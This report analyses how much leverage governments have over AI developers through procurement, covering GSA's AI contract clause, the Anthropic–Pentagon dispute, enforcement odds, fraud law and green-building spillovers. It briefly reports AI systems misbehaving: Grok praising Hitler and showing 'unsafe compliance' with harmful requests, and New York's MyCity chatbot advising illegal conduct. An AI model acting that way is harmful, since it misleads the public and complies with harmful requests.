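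Governments do not always make reliability a priority when they buy technology. Ontario gave accuracy 4% of the marks when it chose its AI scribes. Until December 2018, according to Issues in Science and Technology, contracts under US federal rules generally went to the lowest qualifying bidder, even for information technology. A developer looking at these criteria would have concluded that both buyers cared more about other things than reliability.

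### When compliance pays

Suppose a developer already sells to a government, which then adds a reliability requirement. Four quantities determine whether meeting it is worthwhile:

- V is the profit the developer loses if the government stops buying.
- q is the chance that the government catches a failure and punishes it by ending the purchases.
- S is the gain or loss with other customers from making the change.
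- C is the cost of complying.

A developer that complies keeps V, receives S and pays C. One that doesn't comply keeps V only with probability 1 − q. So compliance pays when:

V + S − C > (1 − q)V

qV + S > C

The table applies this to a requirement that costs $10 million to meet. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | V | q | S | qV + S | Does compliance pay at C = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
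| Fairly good enforcement | 50 | 0.3 | 0 | 15 | Yes |
| Weak enforcement | 50 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Weak enforcement, but other customers like the change | 50 | 0.1 | 6 | 11 | Yes |
| Fairly good enforcement, but other customers dislike the change | 50 | 0.3 | −8 | 7 | No |
| Fairly good enforcement by a small customer | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | No |

With V at $50 million and S at zero, the developer breaks even when q is 0.2. In practice, q depends on testing and penalties. V also limits what a buyer can ask for. Since q can't exceed 1, a requirement that costs more than V + S will drive the developer away, however good the enforcement is.

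A government whose business is worth little to an AI developer can still get changes that cost the developer almost nothing, such as recording the model version in a log or adding a system prompt that tells the model to admit uncertainty. It is less likely to get the developer to retrain a model for it, because that costs much more.

### The government's share of revenue

Anthropic's business with the Pentagon gives a rough idea of V for a leading developer. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That was a ceiling over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026 and at more than $30 billion in April, so the contract came to at most about 0.7% of revenue in February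 and 0.3% in April.

Anthropic had other government business. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March 2026 that hundreds of millions of dollars in expected revenue for the year depended on work connected to the Pentagon. Even $500 million would have been less than 2% of the April figure. OpenAI's Pentagon contract had the same $200 million ceiling over about one year, which is 1.5% of the roughly $13 billion the company took in during 2025. These percentages overstate V, which includes only profit.

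Palantir, by contrast, got about 55% of its revenue from governments in 2024, so it has far more to lose by failing a requirement. But it doesn't train the models that its platform runs. The threat of losing a contract is therefore strongest for a company that cannot fix the models itself. Palantir can switch to a more accurate model, though, which passes some of the pressure on to developers.

The federal government is a bigger customer for AI than one would guess from any single contract. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted federal AI contracts with a potential value of about $4.6 billion in August 2023, up from $355 million a year earlier. Potential value includes options that agencies may never use. Nearly all of the 2023 total was military, and very little of it can have been for LLMs.

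### The one-dollar deals and what followed

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year through OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals. Google offered its own for 47 cents. At those prices, a developer loses money on almost every question an official asks. If V included only current profit, it would be negative, and the developer would be better off without the customer.

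The companies that supplied chatbots to governments for almost nothing expected something in return. Suppose 500,000 officials use a chatbot and each costs the developer $5 a month in computing. The developer then spends $30 million a year on a customer that pays it almost nothing, so it must think having the government as a customer is worth at least that much. Those who think procurement gives governments bargaining power can reasonably reply that this value includes prestige, security accreditation and later sales, and is much larger than current revenue.

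These three benefits don't all give governments the same bargaining power. Prestige is a real benefit, since a hospital or bank may trust a product more if the government uses it, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Security accreditation takes a lot of time and money to obtain, and some private customers value it too. However, because it covers only security, a supplier that fails an accuracy test can probably keep it. Accreditation therefore gives suppliers more reason to enter the market than to fear losing a contract.

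Later sales are the best of the three. A developer that sees a 50% chance of earning $40 million a year for five years has $100 million at stake before discounting, even if it currently earns nothing. With S at zero and C at $10 million, it should comply if q is above 0.1.

But the adoption that makes later sales valuable also makes the agency reluctant to leave. Once staff have built their work around one chatbot, ending the contract disrupts both the agency and the developer, and the developer knows this. The agency therefore has the most leverage just before a deal at a nominal price becomes a paid one, when the developer has spent its money and the agency hasn't yet committed to paying.

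GSA's one-year offers ran out over the summer of 2026, and the deals it announced in October had ordinary commercial discounts, such as 40% off metered use of Claude. That same month, GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland firm called (US)AI (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The firm's discounts on software licences and pilots run until 30 September 2028.

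Metered pricing gives a government agency more leverage over an AI developer. The developer earns less if the agency uses its system less, and if the contract sets no minimum purchase, the agency can move its work elsewhere without paying for what it doesn't use.

### What industry won from GSA

GSA revised its contract clause twice between March and October 2026, and the changes help show how much power the agency and AI developers had over each other. The June draft received more than 75 comments. Will reported that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the draft and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

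Nvidia argued that the June draft would exclude publishers of open models from government contracting, because its terms would apply to companies that have no relationship with the government and cannot comply. In July, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft and other companies also worried about their role in servicing models made by others.

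The trade associations focused on contractors, which stand between the government and LLM providers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that the clause would override a contractor's agreements with LLM providers without giving the contractor any power to change them. It asked for a safe harbour to protect contractors from liability if they failed to comply because a provider refused to cooperate. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, welcomed several of the June changes but asked for a phased timetable and narrower claims to data and intellectual property (PSC (2026)).

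Some companies also warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. This threat is more credible than a threat to stop selling to the government altogether, because agencies have other ways to buy. For the same reason, V is smaller for a single purchasing channel than for the government as a whole. A rule that binds every agency, such as an OMB memo, is harder to avoid.

GSA gave way on a good deal, though not on everything.

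| Subject | March 2026 draft | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | June: purposes set out in the contract or order |
| Refusals | The system may not refuse a request because of the supplier's own policies | June: removed |
| Responsibility for others | The contractor answers for every AI service provider | October: terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
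| Cost of removing the product after termination for cause | The contractor pays, with no cap | October: at most 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | October: at any time |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time | October: right to test kept |
| Commercial terms that conflict with the clause | The clause overrides them | October: still overrides them |

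GSA also softened the truthfulness duty and exempted most internal use by contractors. Crowell & Moring noted that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the revised clause "reflects that engagement" with industry, so there is evidence linking the comments to the changes.

The concessions fit the incentive condition quite well. GSA mostly gave up terms that would have been expensive for developers or impossible for contractors, such as guaranteeing the behaviour of someone else's model. It kept terms that cost suppliers little, such as letting the government test its own copy. A customer that supplies 1% or 2% of revenue should expect roughly this outcome.

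GSA became stricter in two places. The right to suspend use no longer depends on a performance problem. The June draft also excluded LLMs embedded in common products such as word processors, and the Coalition asked for a broader exclusion. GSA narrowed it instead, and the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which the LLM is a material feature. These presumably include Microsoft's Copilot features for office software, so at least one very large supplier did not get everything the industry wanted.

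The 25% cap on removal costs weakens the clause more than it first appears to. On a $1 order like those of 2025, a supplier would have owed at most 25 cents, so it would have worried about losing later sales but not about the bill.

The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, told Will that parts of the final clause could still hamper companies that want to sell to the public sector. That may be true, but suppliers had already got rid of most of the terms they had fought hardest.

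### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rule against refusals in GSA's March draft echoed a dispute under way elsewhere in the government. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* described the draft's licence as "reflective of the Anthropic dispute", in which the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its purchasing power to remove Anthropic's restrictions.

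Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of the American public. In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

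President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, as MeriTalk reported. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. GSA published its March draft the same day.

The department said it needed the models for all lawful purposes. In its view, the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and a supplier should not have a veto. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had broken one of the company's limits. Anthropic denied that it could do this.

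Anthropic held that the two uses should stay off limits even if they were lawful. Amodei argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can infer about people from data the government can buy. He also argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the government was using its power as a buyer to override that objection.

The dispute undermines the assumption that a government's bargaining power will push developers towards more caution, because a buyer can use that power to demand either an accuracy test or the removal of a warning label. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon was indifferent to reliability. The Pentagon has its own rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons, and a buyer can reasonably want to judge for itself whether a system is ready.

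#### What the threat was worth

Anthropic refused openly, so q was 1, and on purely commercial grounds it should have accepted if V + S was greater than C. It gave up a contract with the department worth at most $100 million a year. S may even have been negative, since accepting could have upset other customers and staff. In the days after the refusal, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

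The designation as a supply chain risk threatened Anthropic's business beyond the contract. The government had previously used it only against companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026). Hegseth implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

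Other companies took precautions anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, a design software company that had built AI features on Claude, told investors in May that the dispute might harm its own sales to the government. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Rao had warned in March that Anthropic could lose billions of dollars if the pressure spread to customers with no military work.

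These losses are much larger than V and come more from the government's powers over national security than from its purchases. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar distinction in court, arguing that a department that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). During another standoff in June, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a government order.

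#### The court rulings

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, according to Anthropic's brief (2026). The courts reached opposite results.

| Statute | Court | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military supply chains | Federal district court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March; found it unlawful in August |
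| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on procurement security | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refused an emergency stay on 8 April; upheld the designation on 25 September |

In April the D.C. Circuit judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Defense Department obtains AI (MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026)). In September they ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued integration into its systems was a national security risk covered by the statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

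In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, criticised the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. The ruling could also make the AI that governments use less reliable, because a supplier that fears being designated a risk may hesitate to warn an agency that its product is unfit for some task.

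#### Who gave way

Anthropic kept its two restrictions through the designation and the September defeat. The department had other suppliers, so it did not need Anthropic to drop them. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within about a day of the February deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said that its contract and technical safeguards still protected similar limits.

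A buyer with a small V can therefore be powerful if a competitor will accept its terms. It may not change the company that refuses, but it can get the product it wants from another. Similarly, an agency that sets an accuracy requirement, such as an error rate below 3%, needs only one bidder that can meet it. If no bidder can, the agency cannot credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

Federal agencies also acted as separate customers. GSA removed Anthropic from its main contract schedule in February, after the president's order, but expanded its OneGov deal with the company in October, while the Pentagon still excluded it. A developer that loses one department's business may keep or increase its sales to others, so V for a single agency's requirement can be far below V for the whole government.

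Accuracy should be easier to bargain for than the removal of Anthropic's restrictions. No developer objects to accuracy in principle, so C is mostly the cost of engineering and testing. S is probably positive, because banks and hospitals want accurate answers too. A customer that supplies 1% of a developer's revenue can plausibly speed up an improvement that the developer's other customers would also pay for, but it will find it much harder to get a costly change that nobody else wants.

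## Detecting and penalising failure to meet the standard

A supplier that fails to meet a purchasing standard loses something only if the buyer notices the failure and then acts on it. Multiplying those two probabilities gives the chance of a penalty. If an agency detects 40% of failures and acts on 25% of the ones it detects, the result is:

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

The supplier avoids a penalty for nine in ten failures, however strict the clause is. This makes q equal to 0.1 in the incentive condition, so a supplier with $50 million of profit at stake expects to lose $5 million by ignoring the requirement.

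| Chance of detection | Chance of action | Chance of a penalty | Expected loss on $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 10% | $5 million |
| 100% | 25% | 25% | $12.5 million |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | $20 million |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | $20 million |

Testing more often helps only up to a point. Four independent tests a year, each with a 40% chance of finding the failure, would together have an 87% chance of finding it, but the chance of a penalty would still be only 22%.

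A harsher penalty can also deter suppliers less if officials are reluctant to use it. If an agency deducts $10 million for 60% of failures, each failure costs the supplier $6 million on average, compared with $5 million if the agency imposes a $50 million penalty for 10% of failures.

### Whether agencies can evaluate what they buy

The best evidence on US federal agencies comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the General Services Administration and the defence, homeland security and veterans' departments, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. It picked the cases for variety, so the report can't show how common each problem is. But officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, said they had too few technical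 experts and struggled to write requirements and choose tests.

Several of these purchases left the agency with little to enforce. The disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to save time when buying a generative AI tool for drafting local hazard plans, and then could not require the vendor to run tests after the award. GSA bought maintenance software that came with a chatbot it had not asked for, so it had set no requirements for the chatbot to meet. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which analyses images to find possible military targets, without well-defined requirements. Maven officials later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, and they are adding performance requirements to the follow-on contracts.

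In another FEMA case, staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record of this feedback, and FEMA went on using the vendor for another 12 months. Other FEMA offices using the same contract would have had to discover the problem again. GAO recommended that agencies record such lessons systematically, and all four agencies agreed.

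Staff cuts make detection even harder. In October, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made human oversight of AI unworkable. M-26-04 relies partly on users to report bad outputs, and an agency with too few people to review an AI system's answers will get fewer reports.

Cities have similar problems. Johnson and Dotan (2024) interviewed 19employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. They found that purchasing practices shaped by decades-old laws determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it afterwards. If a city's review applies only above a certain price, a free pilot or a cheap subscription may never reach the people who would test it.

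The GSA clause partly makes up for this by requiring contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This costs the agency nothing, but the contractor is the first to judge whether a violation is material, and it will rarely want to conclude that its own efforts were unreasonable.

### The April 2026 deadline

The trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline for M-25-21's minimum practices on high-impact AI. The table draws on FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

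| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended anything that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review |
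| State | Retired one high-impact use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact |
| GSA | Had ended nothing for non-compliance; its inventory gave no risk levels |
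| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

The result for Veterans Affairs is encouraging, since it had by far the most high-impact uses to document. But a completed field shows only that the agency reported a test, and is little evidence of the test's quality. Homeland Security's silence is the most serious gap. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration and other officers use to identify people from photographs. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

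Reclassifying a system is sometimes right, because an office assistant that drafts emails, for example, is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency making the classification also saves itself work by choosing the lower category. M-25-21 presumes that some uses are high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the government's personnel office, explains that an agency can rebut the presumption by sending written documentation to its own chief AI officer. OPM's August guidance advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

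The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses of AI, but this is weak evidence that it had none. In May, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the agency had not consistently reported an inventory of its AI, which it must do every year. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the agency's inspector general called in September for better classification of high-impact uses.

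Agencies can also get a waiver if a requirement would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". FedScoop found one in use, which waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a tool is easier and removes all the requirements at once.

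### GSA's tests and Grok

GSA has more capacity to test AI than most buyers. It runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can use models from several companies, and it runs a set of performance tests on those models over time. Officials told GAO that they needed the results to judge whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency approves families of models once they pass its evaluations.

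GSA also tested Grok before offering it to agencies. After the chatbot posted praise of Hitler, GSA's safety team tried to reproduce the problem in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and looked for systemic bias. An official said the results showed that agencies could use Grok 4 within GSA's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

Later tests were less favourable. In early 2026 a GSA team circulated a report on Grok to top officials that found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources. GSA kept Grok off USAi, mostly because of safety concerns, but left it on the schedule from which agencies buy. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, replied that the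 agency had reviewed the model rigorously and followed its procedures.

The report shows that a buyer can find a serious fault and take only a small step in response. Unsafe compliance means obeying harmful requests, so the report isn't evidence that Grok gives more wrong answers than its rivals.

Agencies can also penalise a product by not using it. Grok appeared in only three of more than 400 federal AI uses documented in 2025, according to a Reuters count cited by The American Bazaar. The count doesn't show why, though one reason may be that Grok was added to government contracts later than its main competitors. Under the 42-cent deal, xAI loses almost no revenue from low use now, but low use may reduce its later sales.

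### Remedies and their drawbacks

The Energy Department's *Implementation of OMB Memo M-26-04* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a clause that sets out, in order, most of the options open to an agency that decides to act. The department first sends the supplier a written notice. The supplier then has a set period to carry out a corrective plan at its own expense. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or terminate the contract.

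| Remedy | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action | The supplier fixes the product and tests it again | Staff may keep using a faulty product in the meantime |
| Withholding payment | The supplier feels the failure quickly | Useless if the price is nominal |
| Suspension | Wrong answers stop at once | The agency loses the service too |
| Poor performance record | Later buyers can see the failure | Slow, and weak against a supplier with few rivals |
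| Termination for cause | The supplier loses the business | The agency must be able to prove the breach |
| Decommissioning costs | The supplier helps pay for removing its product | The GSA clause caps the supplier's share |

Suspension is the most practical of these remedies for an LLM. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use at any time, so an official who sees a sudden rise in errors can switch the product off without first settling who is at fault. But an agency that has moved its enquiries staff to other work may have nobody to answer the public while the assistant is off.

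Federal agencies can usually end a contract for convenience without alleging fault, and they pay for the work done so far. Termination for cause takes much more work. The supplier can challenge it, and if the agency can't prove the breach, the termination generally becomes one for convenience. A cautious official will therefore often choose termination for convenience from the start. The supplier still loses future sales, but the agency gives up its claim to decommissioning costs, and later buyers see no finding of fault.

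### What it costs to leave a supplier

Decommissioning costs are what the agency spends to remove a product, for example on exporting records and reconnecting other software. Under GSA's June draft, the contracting officer would have set a cap on the supplier's liability for each contract, as Jenner & Block noted. The final clause fixes the cap at 25% of the affected order.

Suppose the benefits agency has placed a $2 million order for its assistant, and removing it would cost $1.2 million. If the agency terminates for cause, the supplier pays at most $500,000 and the agency pays $700,000. The model switch described earlier added 16 wrong answers a day. If each one costs the agency $100 to correct, staying with the supplier costs an extra $584,000 a year:

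$700,000 ÷ $584,000 ≈ 1.2 years

It would take the agency about 14 months to recover the cost of leaving, or about 25 months if it terminated for convenience and paid the whole bill. If the contract has a year left, the cheaper choice is to keep a product that fails the standard. The supplier can do the same calculation, so it knows that the threat to terminate is weak. (The calculation also leaves out the losses of claimants who received wrong answers, because they don't appear in the agency's budget.)

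Even a buyer determined to drop a supplier needs time. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The best way to make the threat of termination credible is to keep an alternative ready. USAi does this for general chatbots by offering several companies' models in one place. Maven officials awarded small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid tying themselves to an AI product that could be displaced, as Google displaced the search engine AltaVista.

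FEMA could not share its damage model's outputs with state and federal partners because it had not secured the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. An agency without such rights may also find it hard to move its records to a new supplier.

### Whether a wrong answer can breach "reasonable efforts"

The table compares the GSA clause, which requires reasonable efforts, with a contract that caps the error rate at 3%, on the assumption that the agency's test was large enough to determine that rate.

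| Case | Breach of "reasonable efforts"? | Breach of a 3% ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer from a product that the supplier tested properly | No | No |
| 5% of answers wrong, despite careful testing and a prompt warning to the agency | Probably not | Yes |
| 5% wrong after the supplier switched to a cheaper model without testing it | Probably | Yes |
| 2% wrong, but the supplier ignored three months of reports about the same false deadline | Probably | No |

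A supplier can breach the duty, but to prove it the agency needs evidence of what the supplier knew and what it did next. The agency can create some of that evidence by sending the supplier dated, written reports of serious errors, which the supplier will struggle to justify ignoring. Test results from competing products would also help. If three rival products each get 2% of the test questions wrong and this supplier's product gets 8% of the same questions wrong, the supplier's efforts start to look unreasonable.

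The Energy Department's clause is similarly weak at first, because the supplier warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs. But once the department gives notice of repeated or systemic errors, the supplier must take reasonable corrective measures at no extra cost. This duty is easier to enforce, since both sides know which errors it covers. The same letter instructs contracting officers to include minimum accuracy thresholds in their solicitations. This goes beyond what M-26-04 requires, and it would let the department avoid most arguments about what is reasonable.

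### Making a requirement material to payment

M-26-04 tells agencies to identify its relevant requirements explicitly as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". Vought's stated purpose is to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a failure. The wording also matters under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

The US False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

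The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court explained this test in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic whose staff lacked required qualifications and supervision. Her parents sued the clinic's owner for billing Medicaid, the public health programme, as if the treatment had met the rules. The Court held that a bill describing a service can be fraudulent if it omits a material violation and the omission makes the description misleading.

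It also called the materiality standard "demanding". A label in the contract is relevant to materiality but doesn't decide it. If the government pays in full despite actually knowing about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

The Energy Department followed Vought's instruction closely. Its clause makes compliance with the unbiased AI principles and the contract's transparency duties a material requirement and a condition of payment. After *Escobar*, however, the department must also treat compliance as material in practice. If officials learn that a product keeps generating fake sources but continue to pay the invoices, the supplier can cite those payments in its defence, which can make later breaches harder to punish.

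The clause came out two months after OMB's deadline for updated procedures. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. These include Los Alamos, which had the waived tool, and Oak Ridge, which had the reclassified uses.

Ordinary hallucinations are a poor basis for a fraud case, because buyers know that LLMs produce them and the supplier usually doesn't know which answers are wrong. A supplier is at much greater risk if it reports a 2% error rate after its own tests found 8%. The clause attaches the same label to ideological neutrality. This is more troubling because a supplier could face a fraud suit over a standard that nobody has defined well.

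### The eClinicalWorks settlement

The closest precedent for a rigged AI test is a case about medical records software. From 2011 the US government paid doctors to adopt electronic records if they used certified products. To be certified, a product had to pass tests by an approved body. One requirement was that it could use standard drug codes from a complete database.

The Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks, a large Massachusetts vendor, never built that function properly. According to the government, the company learned which 16 drug codes the test would use and typed only those into its software. The software passed the test. The government also alleged that it kept inaccurate audit logs and did not reliably check for dangerous drug interactions. Doctors who bought the software then claimed federal payments, believing it met the standard.

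In May 2017 the company and three of its founders agreed to pay nearly $155 million, without admitting liability. The company also had to let an independent organisation monitor its software quality for five years, and to offer customers free upgrades or help moving their data to a competitor.

The 16 codes were equivalent to a leaked benchmark. Suppose the supplier of the benefits assistant trains its model on stolen test questions, certifies an error rate below 3% and sends 24 monthly invoices for $50,000 each. If a court treated the product as worthless, damages would be three times the $1.2 million invoiced, or $3.6 million. Penalties on the 24 invoices would bring the total to between $3.9 million and $4.3 million. The 25% cap would limit decommissioning costs to $300,000 on a $1.2 million order.

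The case also began without an audit. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's government, noticed the faults and sued, and received about $30 million of the settlement. Rewards on that scale can make up for some of an agency's weakness at detecting faults, because people who install or build a product often know about its faults long before an auditor does. They work only if the contract contains claims specific enough to be proved false, such as eClinicalWorks's certification that its product had particular functions. A promise to make "reasonable efforts" contains little that anyone could prove false.

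### AI products that governments dropped

There are few public cases of a government ending an AI contract because the product was unreliable. One of the clearest in the GAO report is SoKat, a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The veterans' department retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. That decision was sensible, but it did not involve a finding that the supplier had broken a term of the contract. FEMA has since retired its damage model and its planning tool, but GAO does not say why.

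Deloitte repaid part of its fee for the Australian report, but the client had bought a report, not an AI system. The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over permitted uses rather than its reliability.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's cloud AI service, is the closest example of a government dropping an AI product for giving wrong answers. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found it telling employers that they could take their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. The city added warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026, 22 months after The Markup's report, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced that he would shut it down, mainly to save about half a million dollars.

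## What earlier purchasing standards changed

A spillover is an improvement that a supplier makes for a government customer and then includes in the product it sells to everyone else. Nobody has had time to measure spillovers from the LLM rules, since the GSA clause took effect only in October 2026. But governments have long used their purchases to encourage improvements such as greener buildings and more energy-efficient computers, and researchers have studied whether private buyers ended up with them too.

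### Green buildings in California

Forty Californian cities had adopted some kind of green building policy by 2008. Most of these policies required new municipal buildings to meet LEED, a standard run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. Developers earn points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land, and the building's certificate depends on the total.

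Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied whether private developers followed green procurement policies that didn't bind them. They compared 26 cities that had such a policy with 180 that had none, matching them on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' concern for the environment. For each year its policy had been in force, a city had about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED than the matched cities. This is a large effect, since the average total over eight years was 7.4.

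The main doubt is that the matching may have missed differences between cities that choose a green policy and cities that don't. When Simcoe and Toffel looked at how registrations changed after each city adopted its policy, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The evidence from neighbouring cities is somewhat firmer. Eighty cities that had no policy but bordered one that did gained about 12% more private registrations than their matched group, and that result held up in both analyses.

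Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Developers were reluctant to plan a LEED building until local architects and contractors knew the standard, and architects had little reason to learn it until developers asked for it. The cities' own projects gave architects their first LEED work. The number of LEED-accredited professionals rose faster in cities with a policy, by about nine a year. The effect was no bigger in cities with greener voters, which suggests that the policies didn't work mainly by making people aware of LEED.

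The LEED study contains a warning against assuming the same would happen elsewhere. Government paid for 26% of maintenance and repair construction in the US, but it supplies perhaps 1% or 2% of a leading LLM developer's revenue. LEED buildings also rented for 3–5% more than similar ones. The study didn't measure how much energy the extra buildings saved, and LEED gives more weight to design features than to actual energy use.

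### Energy Star computers and French software

In April 1993 President Clinton gave federal agencies 180 days to stop buying computers, monitors and printers that did not meet the Environmental Protection Agency's Energy Star requirements. One reason given in his order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), was that the government was the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. The first specification required machines to drop to 30 watts or less when idle, which anyone with a power meter could check.

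By July 1994 there were more than 2,000 compliant products from all the major manufacturers, according to EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer*. This is often the first example people cite to argue that governments can change a market by buying from it. But the EPA was already signing voluntary agreements with manufacturers the year before the order, as Johnson and Zoi's *Energy Star Computers* (1992) describes, and laptop makers had developed power-saving features to make batteries last longer. The order probably sped up the change, but without a comparison group nobody can say by how much.

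A later order shows how a buyer can misjudge the market. In 2001 President Bush told agencies to buy, where possible, products that used one watt or less on standby. Too few desktop computers met that limit, so officials had to relax it to three watts for them. An agency that demands a 3% error rate from a benefits assistant, when no bidder can deliver it, will have to relax its requirement too.

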